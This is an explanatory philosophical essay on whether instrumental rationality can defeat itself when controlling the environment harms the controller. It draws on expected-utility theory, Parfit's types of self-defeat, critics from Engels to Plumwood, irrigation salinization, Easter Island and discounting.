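# Can instrumental rationality defeat itself when control of the environment harms the controller?

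## What instrumental rationality, control and self-defeat mean

Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Those means often include controlling one's surroundings, as when farmers divert rivers or people heat their homes. Some environmental thinkers have argued that such control can destroy what the controller depends on, and that instrumental rationality then defeats the goals it serves. Judging that argument requires defining its terms first, because most of them have more than one meaning.

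Irrigation is one example. Suppose a farmer in a dry district wants a good crop of wheat every year and waters her fields from a canal. The water carries a little dissolved salt, most of which stays in the soil after the wheat takes up some of the water and the sun evaporates much of the rest. Where a field drains badly, too little water seeps down past the roots to carry the salt away, so the salt builds up every season. For years she harvests far more than rain alone would have given her. Then the yields begin to fall, and eventually hardly anything will grow on the land, however much she waters it.

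This does happen to farmers, though it is hard to say how often. The United Nations' food and agriculture agency, FAO (2024), estimated that salt affects about 10 per cent of the world's irrigated cropland, but warned that the data are limited. It listed poor-quality irrigation water and inadequate drainage among the causes, and estimated yield losses of up to 70 per cent in the worst-affected countries. The assessment, as quoted by EcoWatch, calls the gradual build-up of salt that people cause "secondary salinization". But the agency's estimate for rainfed cropland was also about 10 per cent, and some soils are naturally salty, so the irrigated figure does not measure the damage that irrigation does.

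The farmer in the example is the controller, meaning the agent that exercises control. A controller could also be a group, an organism or a machine. She controls the moisture of the soil. The salt is feedback, an effect of her action that changes the conditions of her later actions. If she had taken less water than the canal could supply, she would have exercised restraint, which here means choosing less control than is available.

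### Means and ends

The simplest account of instrumental rationality is about coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts "suitable means to her ends". She is instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will reach it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames kill him. None of his beliefs is false and his end is not odd, but he is incoherent because he does not intend the escape that he knows his survival requires.

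This sort of coherence is a weak requirement, and it does not depend on true beliefs. A driver who intends to reach Memphis and stays on the wrong highway because he believes it goes there is coherent. A chain of sensible-looking steps can also fail to achieve its end. The same entry describes Ryan Millsap's example of Kenny, who is preparing a display on Marie Antoinette and needs both a loaf and a cake. One way to bake a loaf is to bake a giant loaf, but that uses up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. A means to a means can undermine the end, which is one reason philosophers are wary of the rule that a reason for an end is also a reason for anything that would bring it about. The farmer's position is similar. Flooding the field is a means to moist soil, and moist soil is a means to growing wheat every year, but the flooding eventually makes it impossible to grow wheat there.

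Coherence also gives little help when the means are uncertain, as most means are. Decision theorists deal with uncertainty by way of expected utility, and some philosophers hold that maximising it is simply what rationality about means and ends consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives this formula:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), with the sum taken over every outcome o in the set O

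Here A is an act, such as opening the sluice. O is the set of possible outcomes, and o is any one of them. P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. (Decision theorists disagree about how to understand the supposition, but this makes no difference in cases like the farmer's.) U(o) is the utility of o, a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it to the other outcomes. Each outcome's probability is multiplied by its utility, and Σ means adding up the results. The rational act is the one with the highest total, or any of them if several tie.

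The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6, and she assigns a utility of 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they are 8, 4 and 2, she ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so she should leave it.

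The farmer's choice has the same structure. Suppose heavy watering will give her full harvests for as long as she farms, with utility 10, unless the field salts up, which has utility 0. On her evidence, the chance of salting is 0.3. Light watering will give her modest harvests for certain, with utility 6. Heavy watering then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for light watering, so she should water heavily.

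Nothing in the formula requires a rational agent to look after itself. Decision theorists now usually treat utility as a measure of preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person may prefer giving money to charity over lavish dinners, or sacrificing his own life over letting his child die. David Hume went further in the eighteenth century, arguing that it was not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

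In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished two theories. On the Self-interest Theory, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. On the Instrumental Theory, a person has most reason to do whatever will best achieve his present aims, and no aim is irrational. Parfit thought the second theory too permissive. He imagined a man who would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, merely because he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. It is difficult to call this man fully rational. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, agrees and argues that reason requires at least some concern for one's own future. They may well be right about rationality as a whole, but instrumental rationality concerns only the fit between means and goals, so an agent can have plenty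 of it while caring nothing for its own survival.

The phrase "ecological rationality" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. The political theorist John Dryzek and the philosopher Val Plumwood use it for reasoning that preserves the ecological basis on which reasoners depend. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses it for the fit between a simple rule of thumb and the setting in which people apply it.

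### Control

The engineering sense of control is more useful here than the broader everyday sense of dominating something. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises the opening chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback systems, describes a loop of sensing, computation and actuation as central to the subject. The controller measures some quantity, compares it with a desired value, acts to reduce the difference, and then measures again. Course notes from the University of South Australia use the example of a person in a shower, who feels the water, compares it with the temperature she wants, and adjusts the taps. She also needs a model of the process, meaning some idea of what turning each tap will do. In the farmer's case, the loop has a probe in the soil, a target for moisture, and a sluice.

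Control in this sense means steering the environment towards a particular state or holding it there. A herd of cattle that tramples a riverbank influences its environment a good deal but does not control it, because it does neither.

A controller can fail at its own task, or it can succeed by the standard it has set and still end up worse off. Shower water takes a few seconds to respond to the tap, so an impatient bather turns the tap too far and alternates between too hot and too cold. FBSwiki lists this sort of instability among the drawbacks of badly used feedback. The farmer's control, by contrast, works. Her probe reads correctly and the moisture stays on target year after year, but salt, which she does not measure, builds up. Engineers speak of feedback wherever two systems influence each other, and by that definition there are two feedbacks between the farmer and her field. One runs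 through moisture, which she uses to correct her watering. The other runs through salt, which has no effect on what she does until the yields drop.

### Harm to the controller and goal defeat

"Worse off" could mean two things. One is harm to the controller, which is damage to its survival, health or ability to act. The other is goal defeat, which occurs when the controller achieves its goals less well than it would have if it had held back. The two occur together in many of the cases that worry environmental writers, but each can occur alone.

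A person can be harmed without his goal being defeated, as in a case of Parfit's that Chappell quotes under the title "My Heroic Death". A man chooses to die painfully to save the lives of several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and most wants to save these people. If he had refused, he would have felt no remorse, and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. His choice harms him severely but achieves his goal.

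Control can defeat a goal without harming the controller. Suppose a man likes to watch the warblers in the thicket behind his house. He cuts the thicket back to see them better, and keeps it cut, so the warblers nest elsewhere. His health and powers are unchanged, but he sees fewer birds than he would have if he had left the thicket alone.

The definition of goal defeat compares what happened with what would have happened under restraint. The salted field harms the farmer, since she has lost most of her ability to make a living. Whether it defeats her goals depends on what they were, which the state of the soil can't show. If she wanted wheat every year into old age, and light watering would have provided it, then heavy watering defeated her goal. But if she wanted above all to pay for her children's education, and only the big harvests of the early years could have covered it, then the ruined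 field is a loss that came with meeting her goal, perhaps a terrible one, and there is no goal defeat.

### Bad luck, false beliefs and self-defeat

Suppose that her goals were in fact defeated. It is still an open question whether her instrumental rationality defeated them.

She may just have been unlucky. On the figures above, heavy watering was the better choice, 7 against 6, even with its 30 per cent chance of ruin. If ruin comes, the choice was still rational. Parfit makes a similar distinction in ethics between what is objectively right and what is subjectively right, and illustrates it with a medical example. The objectively right treatment is the one that would in fact be best for the patient. The subjectively right treatment is the one it would be most rational for the doctor to prescribe on the evidence, even if the patient then dies.

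She may instead have been misinformed. Suppose there is clay under the field and the real chance of salting was 0.6. Heavy watering was then worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4, and restraint would have been clearly better. Her choice was still sensible given her false belief about the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing it is gin. His attitudes are coherent even though the drink is poisonous. One can criticise such people for not checking the subsoil or the bottle, but that criticism is about how they formed their beliefs.

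Parfit sets aside another kind of failure, which he blames on incompetence. For example, a thief steals whenever he believes he will not be caught, but the police often catch him, so honesty would have served his interests better. Parfit thinks this is no objection to the Self-interest Theory, because the thief tried to follow the theory and did it badly.

Instrumental rationality should be called self-defeating only when an agent has true beliefs, carries out its choices without error, and chance plays no part, but the agent still achieves its aims less well because it follows the theory, or because it is the kind of agent that follows it. The farmer as described so far is not an example, because she was either unlucky or wrong about her soil. A critic who wants to use her case against instrumental rationality would have to show that her rationality, rather than bad luck or a false belief,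 set back her aims.

### Parfit's classification

Parfit uses two distinctions to explain how self-defeat in this strict sense could happen, with an agent's aims suffering even though it always does what best achieves them. He applies the distinctions to any theory, T, that gives people aims, which he calls their "T-given aims".

A theory is directly self-defeating when successfully following it causes the aims it gives people to be worse achieved. Parfit defines successfully following a theory as doing the act that, of all those possible for the agent, best achieves those aims in actual fact. The unlucky farmer maximised expected utility, but she did not successfully follow her theory in Parfit's sense, because another act open to her would have turned out better. A theory is indirectly self-defeating when its aims are worse achieved because people try to achieve them or, as Adams (1989)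 glosses it, because they have a desire or disposition to follow the theory. Self-defeat is individual if the bad effect arises when one person follows the theory, and collective if it arises only when several do.

These distinctions yield four combinations. Parfit illustrates indirect individual self-defeat with a man whose car has broken down in the desert at night. The man promises the only passing driver a reward for taking him home, but he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Both men know that once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he cannot persuade the driver that he will pay, and he stays stranded. His disposition leaves him there even though he makes no bad choice at any point, and he would have done better had he been trustworthy.

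Parfit uses the term "pure do-gooders" for people who are always disposed to do whatever makes the outcome best. Indirect collective self-defeat would occur if we all became pure do-gooders and in the process lost our strong attachments to particular people and to our own work, which are the source of most happiness. Parfit presents this as probable but does not try to prove it. He also notes that the loss may never occur, since there are few pure do-gooders.

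Direct collective self-defeat is the most familiar combination. When the sea is overfished, each fisherman can do better by trying to catch more, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if they all try. The acts themselves cause the damage, although each act is correct given the fisherman's own aim. The case depends on the fishermen having different aims, since each is concerned with his own catch. If they all had the same aim, they could not best achieve it by failing to follow their theory. If their acts together produced the best outcome, no fisherman could have improved on it by acting differently, so each would have followed the theory successfully.

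Similar reasoning shows why a theory cannot be directly individually self-defeating for a single agent at a single time. An agent who successfully follows the theory does whichever available act best achieves his aim, so no other available act would have achieved it better. For the Self-interest Theory, Parfit extends the point to a series of acts at different times, because that theory always gives a person the same aim, which is that his life as a whole go as well as possible.

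The extension fails when an agent's aims change over time, and the example of the fourth combination is a case of this kind. Parfit says that at each moment he best achieves his present aims by wasting no energy on being tidy, but as a result he achieves less at each later time than he would have in a tidy room. He calls such cases Intertemporal Dilemmas. They have the same structure as the fishermen's problem, except that they involve one person at different times instead of many people.

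The Instrumental Theory is open to these dilemmas because it ties a person's reasons to their present aims. Whether any of these kinds of self-defeat refutes a theory is a separate question, but the classification shows how the farmer's story could be retold as a case of self-defeat. If she had true beliefs about the clay, chance played no part, and she cared each spring only about the coming harvest, she would water heavily every year. She would be right to do so by each spring's goal, but over the years she would harvest less wheat than if she had held back from the start.

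## The environmentalist argument that mastery of nature defeats itself

Several critics of industrial society have argued that the story of the invented farmer with the salted field is typical. They claim that people who master their surroundings tend to destroy what they depend on, and that skill in choosing means to their ends only makes this worse. Friedrich Engels, Max Horkheimer, Gregory Bateson and Val Plumwood wrote four well-known versions of the argument between 1876 and 2002. They disagree about what causes the damage, which affects how widely the argument applies.

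### Unforeseen effects

The oldest version of this argument appears in Engels's unfinished essay on human evolution, *The Part Played by Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man*. Engels thought that other animals merely use nature, whereas human beings master it by making it serve their ends. Goats had eaten the mountains of Greece bare by accident, but people clear land on purpose, to sow crops that they know will multiply.

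In 1876 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, warned readers not to be too proud of mastering nature. In the translation that Climate and Capitalism's *Friedrich Engels* (2012) reprints, he wrote that "nature takes its revenge on us" for each victory. The revenge is a figure of speech for cause and effect. A conquest of nature first has the results people counted on, but later it has others they did not foresee, and these often cancel the first.

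Most of his examples are about clearing forests. People in Mesopotamia, Greece and Asia Minor cut down forests for farmland, and so removed what had collected and stored moisture. Italians on the southern slopes of the Alps used up their pine forests without suspecting that this would undermine the local dairy industry, dry up the mountain springs for most of the year and worsen floods on the plains. He also claimed that the people who spread the potato through Europe spread scrofula, a disease of the neck glands, along with it. According to an editor's note to the essay, doctors widely believed this at the time, but there is no real evidence that potatoes themselves cause the disease, so the example shows that people can also blame an action for remote effects it didn't have.

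Engels was fairly optimistic that ignorance could be overcome. He thought that mastery of nature consists in knowing its laws and applying them correctly, and that science was teaching people to foresee more of the remote effects of their actions. But he also gave the example of Spanish planters in Cuba, who burned the forests on the mountain slopes. The ash fertilised one generation of very profitable coffee trees. The tropical rain then washed the soil away and left bare rock. Engels implies that the planters did not care about this, rather than that they failed to foresee it. He argued that knowledge alone would not solve this problem, because a producer seeking immediate profit has no use for it, and so he called for a revolution in the way society organises production.

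The Alpine farmers may well have defeated their own goals, if they wanted to go on keeping cows, but the planters probably did not. A planter who wanted a fortune within his lifetime and got one achieved his goal, even though the bare rock was a disaster for Cuba and for whoever came after him.

### Reason reduced to an instrument

Horkheimer, who directed the Institute of Social Research, the home of the Frankfurt School of social theorists, began with much the same view as Engels. *The Cunning of Unreason and Nature's Revolt* (Denham 1997) shows that in the 1930s he still approved of mastering nature and blamed the bad results on the social order. In 1935 he wrote that individuals, groups and nations used their power over nature as a weapon against one another instead of following a common plan. He thought mastery could benefit everyone if society were better organised.

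By the early 1940s Horkheimer had changed his mind. He set out his new view in lectures at Columbia University in 1944, published in 1947 as *Eclipse of Reason*. There he distinguished two kinds of reason. Objective reason judges which goals are worth having. Subjective reason, as Denham explains, only works out how likely different results are and fits the means to a goal that someone has already chosen. This is very close to maximising expected utility. Horkheimer thought that subjective reason had displaced objective reason, so that people no longer had a way to ask whether a goal was reasonable in itself.

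In an excerpt that Rollins College's *Max Horkheimer, "The Revolt of Nature"* reproduces, Horkheimer concludes from this that the exploitation of nature has no aim set by reason "and therefore no limit". The lack of a limit does not follow, because an agent whose reason is purely instrumental can still have goals that it can fully achieve. Someone who wants her house at 20 degrees turns the heating off when it gets there. The inference works better for goals that nobody can fully achieve, such as profit or power. Horkheimer himself says that modern man has lost every aim except self-preservation, but a person who cares about self-preservation has an excellent reason to limit any exploitation that threatens his life.

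Horkheimer's "revolt of nature" is mostly a revolt of human nature. *Preliminary Notes and Quotes for a Post on Marxism and Technology* (The Charnel-House, 2011) quotes the argument at length. To dominate the world around them, people have to organise, obey orders and suppress many of their own impulses. They invent more and more devices, and then have to serve them to survive. The rewards do not make up for what they have given up, so resentment builds. A demagogue can then offer to release the suppressed impulses while using them to crush other people, as Horkheimer thought the Nazis had done.

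In this argument, mastery of nature harms the controller's freedom and judgement. Horkheimer writes that turning everything into means leads to "the liquidation of the subject who is supposed to use them" (quoted in TheCollector's *Horkheimer on the Eclipse of Reason*). *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which he wrote with Theodor Adorno, has a similar thesis. *Domination by nature* (2025) summarizes it as the claim that active domination over nature ends in passive domination by nature, and notes that readers have interpreted the book in many different ways.

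A society could suffer all this and still keep its soil and forests in good condition. Whether the harm also defeats people's goals depends on what they wanted mastery for. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, wrote that the technical apparatus of society defeats its purpose *if* that purpose is to create a humane existence. He thought its rationality was even more suspect if it had some other purpose, but that is an objection to the purpose itself.

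### Arcs and circuits

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave a much more exact account of how purposeful action could go wrong. His *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) reprints a lecture and a conference paper from the summer of 1968 that both use ideas from cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves.

Bateson's basic model is a steam engine with a governor. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outwards, which cuts the fuel supply and slows the engine down. The causes run in a circle, and the speed stays constant because the fuel supply varies. Bateson thought that bodies, societies and ecosystems all consist of many such circuits joined together, and that they also contain parts that would grow exponentially if nothing checked them. Every species in an oak wood can produce more young than it needs to replace the parents, so the wood stays in balance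 only because the species compete with and depend on one another. If someone kills the thrushes, other parts of the wood will change quickly until they settle into a new state.

Bateson next argued that consciousness can receive only a selection of what goes on in the mind. He compared it to a television screen, which cannot show everything that happens inside the television because any circuits added to report the missing events would contain further events to report. He thought that people's purposes largely determine the selection. Suppose a person wants D. She notices that B leads to C and that C leads to D, so she does B. The world is full of causal loops, and her straight line of reasoning covers only part of one, which Bateson calls an arc of a circuit. The rest of the circuit may run from D back to something she needs, but she does not think about it because it does not help her get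 D.

In the farmer's case, the arc runs from the sluice through moist soil to the wheat. The salt is in the rest of the circuit, and thinking about it does not help her grow this year's crop.

Bateson was especially worried about what eventually stops a process once people have upset its usual checks. A healthy body regulates its breathing by reacting to a build-up of carbon dioxide, which is fairly harmless. A diver who learns to ignore this signal can stay down longer, but then lack of oxygen may be what stops him. Similarly, if only the food supply limits a population, the survivors will be half starved and will overgraze the remaining food, often beyond recovery. Such emergencies also lead people to sacrifice long-term wisdom for whatever will help now, even when they dimly know that it will not last.

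Bateson estimated that people had been thinking purposively for at least a million years, so he needed to explain why it had become dangerous. He mainly blamed technology, which had made conscious purpose powerful enough to upset the balance of the body, society and the living world. He also blamed organisations. When a Mr Smith enters his company's boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the company's purposes, and the wider and wiser parts of his mind have little chance to correct him. Bateson hoped people could correct this way of thinking through activities that engage more of the mind, including love, the arts, religion and contact with animals.

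The evidence he offered for the psychological part is thin. His main example is medicine, where researchers choose a problem such as polio, solve it, and move on to cancer, so that medicine ends up as a "bag of tricks" with little understanding of the body as a whole. He granted that some of the tricks were very valuable, and he described no harm from the polio vaccine. He also admitted that very little was known about how consciousness selects what it receives. The mechanism is plausible, and most people can remember chasing a goal and overlooking something obvious. But the lecture does not show how often this happens or how hard it is to correct.

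In his lecture *Form, Substance, and Difference*, Bateson (1970) argued that biologists had been wrong to treat the breeding individual, the family line or the subspecies as the unit of survival in evolution. He said that an organism that chooses its moves to secure its own survival will end up destroying its environment, and therefore itself. He concluded that the unit of survival is a flexible organism together with its flexible environment.

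The fact that organisms depend on their environments does not show that an organism concerned for its own survival will destroy its environment. If it knows that it needs the environment, the same concern gives it a reason to protect it. Bateson said that the previous hundred years had demonstrated empirically that organisms focused on their own survival destroy their environments, and that the process might very easily reach its extreme within twenty years. It did not, although being wrong about the timing does not refute the mechanism he proposed.

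### Remoteness from the consequences

The philosopher Val Plumwood traced people's failure to see their dependence on nature to culture and politics. Her book *Environmental Culture* (2002) argues that Western thought since Plato has treated reason as separate from nature and superior to it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the same habit of mind has led men to deny that they depend on women, and powerful people to deny that they depend on those they keep powerless. People who think of themselves chiefly as reasoners, and of nature as mere material for reason to work on, will not think to ask what nature does for them, even though they still depend on it. As Australian Book Review's *Rampaging Rationalism* (2003) summarizes the result, "the masters of the world" endanger themselves because they take no account of the ecosystems that support them.

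She adds a second, political cause. Privileged people can arrange to live far from the effects of their decisions. Suppose the board of an irrigation company sits in a city several hundred miles from the fields it waters. The directors see the revenue every quarter but not the salt in the fields, and they can ignore any report about it without suffering for it. By the time the salt affects the revenue, they may have retired. The farmers know exactly what is happening but cannot stop the irrigation.

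People who cannot see their dependence on nature have a false picture of the world. The directors, by contrast, may have an accurate picture, but the harm falls on someone else.

Plumwood supports her case by linking fisheries science to overfishing, irrigation to salty land, and refrigeration to the hole in the ozone layer. But fisheries scientists also supplied much of the evidence that people were overfishing, and the ozone hole is one of the better examples of people correcting a mistake. Chemists worked out that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were damaging the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to start cutting production of these gases. They did this for ordinary instrumental reasons, chiefly to prevent skin cancer and crop damage.

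### The argument in five steps

The following reconstruction covers most of what Engels's forest example has in common with the work of Bateson and Plumwood, although these writers were not defending a single argument. Horkheimer's revolt of human nature fits it only loosely.

1. Instrumental reasoning attends to what bears on a chosen end.
2. It therefore neglects the rest of the system.
3. The controller depends on the rest of the system.
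4. The damage that this neglect causes grows with the controller's power.
5. So better instrumental reasoning defeats its own ends.

The first premise is ambiguous because "what bears on a chosen end" can mean two things. It might mean everything that actually affects whether the agent achieves the end. In that case the premise describes a good instrumental reasoner, but the argument fails at the next two steps. The drainage of the field affects whether the farmer will have wheat every year, so it is not part of "the rest of the system". The same goes for anything else she needs to achieve her goal. If she neglects only what has no effect on her goal, the neglect cannot defeat the goal, although it might still harm her if the goal does not require her to stay healthy or alive.

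Alternatively, the phrase might mean whatever the agent happens to notice on the short path to her end. Neglect then follows easily, but the premise describes someone who stops thinking too early. The formula for expected utility does not allow such neglect, since it counts *every* possible outcome of an act, including a salted field that she never intended.

Engels's essay contains a good counterexample to the second premise. He remarks that a wolf does not spare the doe that would give it young deer the following year, whereas a hunter does. The hunter spares her because he reasons about means and ends and thinks further ahead than the wolf can. The Greek goats stripped the mountains without reasoning about ends. So not all instrumental reasoners neglect what they depend on, and animals that don't reason this way can neglect it too.

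Bateson has a better reply to this than the other critics. On his account, having a purpose itself narrows attention, so even a conscientious person will tend to form a false picture of her surroundings, and her mistakes will be biased in a particular direction. This is not strictly self-defeat under Parfit's distinctions, because it involves false beliefs. But it would be more serious than confusing petrol with gin, because the habit of looking for means to an end would be producing the false beliefs.

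The reply shows less than Bateson needed, though. His television argument proves that a mind cannot be conscious of everything in itself, but the farmer does not need to be. She needs to know about salt, and she can deliberately look for side effects by testing the drainage or asking what happened to other people's fields. Bateson himself deliberately looked for loops that other people had missed in his conference paper. He still has a point that a person may not know which loops matter until she has already disturbed them. John Dryzek has raised a similar difficulty about the complexity of ecosystems. This difficulty depends on what an agent can find out, which the five steps do not mention.

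Bateson also doubted that knowing about the circuits would give anyone control over them, since "the part can never control the whole". His example was Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who thought he could control public opinion. To do so, he needed spies to tell him what people were saying about his propaganda, which meant he was responding to the public. Bateson concluded that simple one-way control is impossible. He was probably right, but control in the engineering sense isn't one-way. A bather with her hand under the shower responds to the water's temperature and controls it at the same time. If Bateson's point is only that controllers must pay attention to feedback, it is good advice that serves their ends.

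### A more rational form of reason

Plumwood might seem to give up the argument herself because, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she says that much of what passes for rationality is highly irrational, and offers a conception of reason that is "more rational". On this conception, rationality is balance and harmony among a creature's identities, faculties and ends, given the kind of being it is. Someone who destroys what all their ends depend on is plainly out of balance, but they are also bad at choosing means. A defender of instrumental rationality can therefore agree with Plumwood that this person is irrational without changing the theory.

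This concedes a lot, because if the masters of the world go wrong by failing to see what they depend on, they are reasoning badly about means, and better instrumental reasoning would help. The second premise then describes careless reasoners, many of whom are powerful.

However, reason, as Plumwood understands it, also involves judging whether a creature's ends fit together and suit the kind of being it is, while instrumental rationality takes ends as given. She could say that the Cuban planter was irrational because he chose a poor life for a human being, which he could not have learned by becoming better at choosing means. She is also criticizing a culture. Perhaps a perfect instrumental reasoner would notice the salt, but companies and ministries are not perfect reasoners, and they may have rules against counting it. This is her best reply, but it makes her argument a criticism of particular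 institutions and leaves open whether they are bad because they reason instrumentally or because they do it poorly. Her separate argument that prudence is the wrong attitude to nature does not depend on anyone making mistakes.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas accused Horkheimer and Adorno of criticising reason so thoroughly in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that they undermined their own criticism, which relied on reason. *Postmetaphysical Conundrums* defends *Eclipse of Reason* against a similar charge, partly because that book offers a developed solution to the crisis it describes. This defence has some merit, since Horkheimer wanted objective and subjective reason to criticise each other and eventually be reconciled. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) makes a similar case for *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, noting that the book's stated aim was to prepare the way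 for a positive conception of enlightenment. On these readings, Horkheimer was attacking reason that had become only an instrument, and did not object to choosing good means to good ends.

### Who depends on what

The third premise is true of humanity as a whole, which needs breathable air, fertile soil and a tolerable climate. It is less often true of a particular controller and environment. The directors of the irrigation company do not depend on the fields for food, and they can sell their shares. The planters could take their money elsewhere.

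This is a particular problem for Plumwood's version. Decision-makers who are more remote from the damage are less likely to correct it, but they are also less likely to be hurt by it. Remoteness therefore helps explain why powerful people do so much harm, but it also makes the harm less likely to defeat their own goals. The harm might eventually reach them if enough of them do the same thing in enough places, but then it would result from their combined actions. One can think the directors are behaving disgracefully, as Plumwood surely would, without thinking they are behaving irrationally.

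Bateson's claim about the unit of survival has the same weakness. An organism that destroys its environment destroys itself only if it cannot leave and cannot replace what the environment provided. Bateson knew that organisms could leave, since he mentions that some have adapted in the course of evolution by moving elsewhere. His claim is most convincing where there is nowhere else to go, as with the atmosphere.

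### Power and skill

The fourth premise is plausible, since a controller with little power can do only limited damage. A man with a spade, for example, cannot salt a whole valley. But a more powerful controller can also do more good and repair more of the damage, so the argument depends on whether the harm grows faster than the benefit as power increases.

To illustrate, suppose that a controller can apply any amount of control c, up to some maximum. The benefit is 10 × c, and the damage is c², which starts small and grows quickly. The net benefit is 10c − c², which peaks at 25 when c is 5. A reasoner who sees only the benefit always uses as much control as she has, while one who also sees the damage stops at 5.

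| Most control available | Result if she ignores the damage | Result if she counts the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 12 | −24 | 25 |

While neither has much power, the two reasoners do equally well, so nobody could tell from the results which was the better reasoner. This may be why people could think purposively for a million years without wrecking the planet, as Bateson supposed. Once the available control passes 5 units, every increase makes the first reasoner worse off. With 8 units she still ends up better off than when she started, but she suffers goal defeat because she would have done better by holding back.

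The second reasoner never loses by having more power, because she does not have to use it. She is also the better instrumental reasoner, since she takes account of more of what affects her goal. So the argument's conclusion confuses two meanings of "better". Better instrumental reasoning can defeat its own ends if it means having stronger means and using them to the full. But if it means choosing the means that best serve those ends, the example shows that better reasoning helps to achieve them.

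The example makes the second reasoner's task too easy. She knows the formula for the damage, she acts alone, and she cares about the whole result, not just the early part. A critic who wanted to defend the fifth step would have to remove at least one of these advantages.

### Easter Island

Plumwood, like many other writers, uses Easter Island (Rapa Nui) as a scenario for ecological self-destruction. In the story that Jared Diamond made famous in *Collapse* (2005), Polynesian settlers cut down the island's palm forest, partly to move their giant stone statues. Without trees they could no longer build large canoes for fishing at sea, and the soil eroded. Food ran short, people fought over it, and a population of perhaps 15,000 or more had fallen to a few thousand by the time Dutch ships arrived in 1722.

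If this is right, it fits the five steps almost perfectly. The islanders pursued a goal that mattered to them, neglected the forest that kept them alive, and had no way to leave once the big trees were gone.

The forest disappeared because people cut and burned a lot of it, and probably also because the rats that came with the settlers ate the palm nuts. But the evidence for a collapse in population before Europeans arrived now looks weak. Researchers believed the early population was very large partly because they thought the island had extensive rock gardens, where farmers spread broken stone over the soil to keep in moisture and supply minerals. Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis for Rapa Nui*, used satellite images and machine learning to map these gardens. They found less than one square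 kilometre, whereas earlier estimates had ranged from about four to more than twenty. Gardens on that scale could have helped to feed a few thousand people, roughly the number that the first European visitors reported.

Genetic evidence also counts against a collapse. A severe fall in population leaves traces in the DNA of the survivors' descendants, because they inherit from fewer ancestors. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar et al., 2024) analyses the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950, and reports no sign of a collapse in the 1600s. The genomes fit a small population that grew steadily until the 1860s. Fifteen genomes can rule out a disaster on the scale Diamond describes more confidently than they can rule out a modest decline, and the map of the gardens does not include everything that people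 ate. But two quite different methods have failed to find the collapse, so the burden of proof is now on those who believe it happened.

Cutting down the forest may still have been a mistake. The islanders lost their timber and, with it, their large canoes, and they might have lived better if they had kept more trees. That would still be goal defeat, but nobody knows enough about their goals or their alternatives to say whether that happened. The evidence does undermine the inference from a ruined forest to a ruined society. The rock gardens gave the islanders a partial form of exit, since they replaced some of the shelter and moisture that the trees had provided. The best-documented collapse came in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off a large part of the population and smallpox killed many of those who remained.

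## A single agent that foresees the damage

We can stipulate an invented agent's goals and alternatives, which we can't do for the people of Rapa Nui. This makes it easier to see the strongest reply to the self-defeat argument, that restraint is also an option, so an agent that foresees the damage and minds it will hold back.

The proof takes three lines:

1. Let S be the set of acts open to the agent, and suppose that one of them, R, is restraint.
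2. The agent chooses an act A* such that EU(A*) ≥ EU(A) for every act A in S.
3. R is in S, so EU(A*) ≥ EU(R).

An agent that maximises expected utility cannot expect to do worse than it would by holding back, whether it controls a field, a fishery or the atmosphere.

The proof does not rule out bad luck or misjudged damage. S also contains only this agent's acts, so a fisherman who shares the sea with others cannot choose how much they fish. These limits don't help the critic's case against a single agent that knows what its control will do. But the damage counts in line 2 only as much as the agent minds it, and it may mind late damage very little.

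### A gain now and a loss later

Suppose that restraint yields 10 in every period, while intensive control yields 16 now and 4 in every later period. The agent knows this, and it weights benefits by a discount factor, δ, which is a number between 0 and 1. A benefit one period from now counts δ times as much as the same benefit now, a benefit two periods away counts δ² times as much, and so on. The totals are:

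Restraint: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

Control: 16 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Compared with restraint, control gives the agent 6 more now and 6 less in every later period. The discounted later losses total 6δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 6 only if δ is below 0.5. With δ at 0.9, the agent values restraint at 100 and control at 52, so it holds back. With δ at 0.4, it values restraint at about 16.7 and control at about 18.7, so it chooses control.

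Suppose a farmer with a discount factor of 0.4 salts her field, knowing that this will ruin it. For the rest of her life she harvests 4 a year, when she could have had 10. This harms her, but it doesn't defeat her goal. She wanted the largest total after discounting, and restraint would have given her a smaller one.

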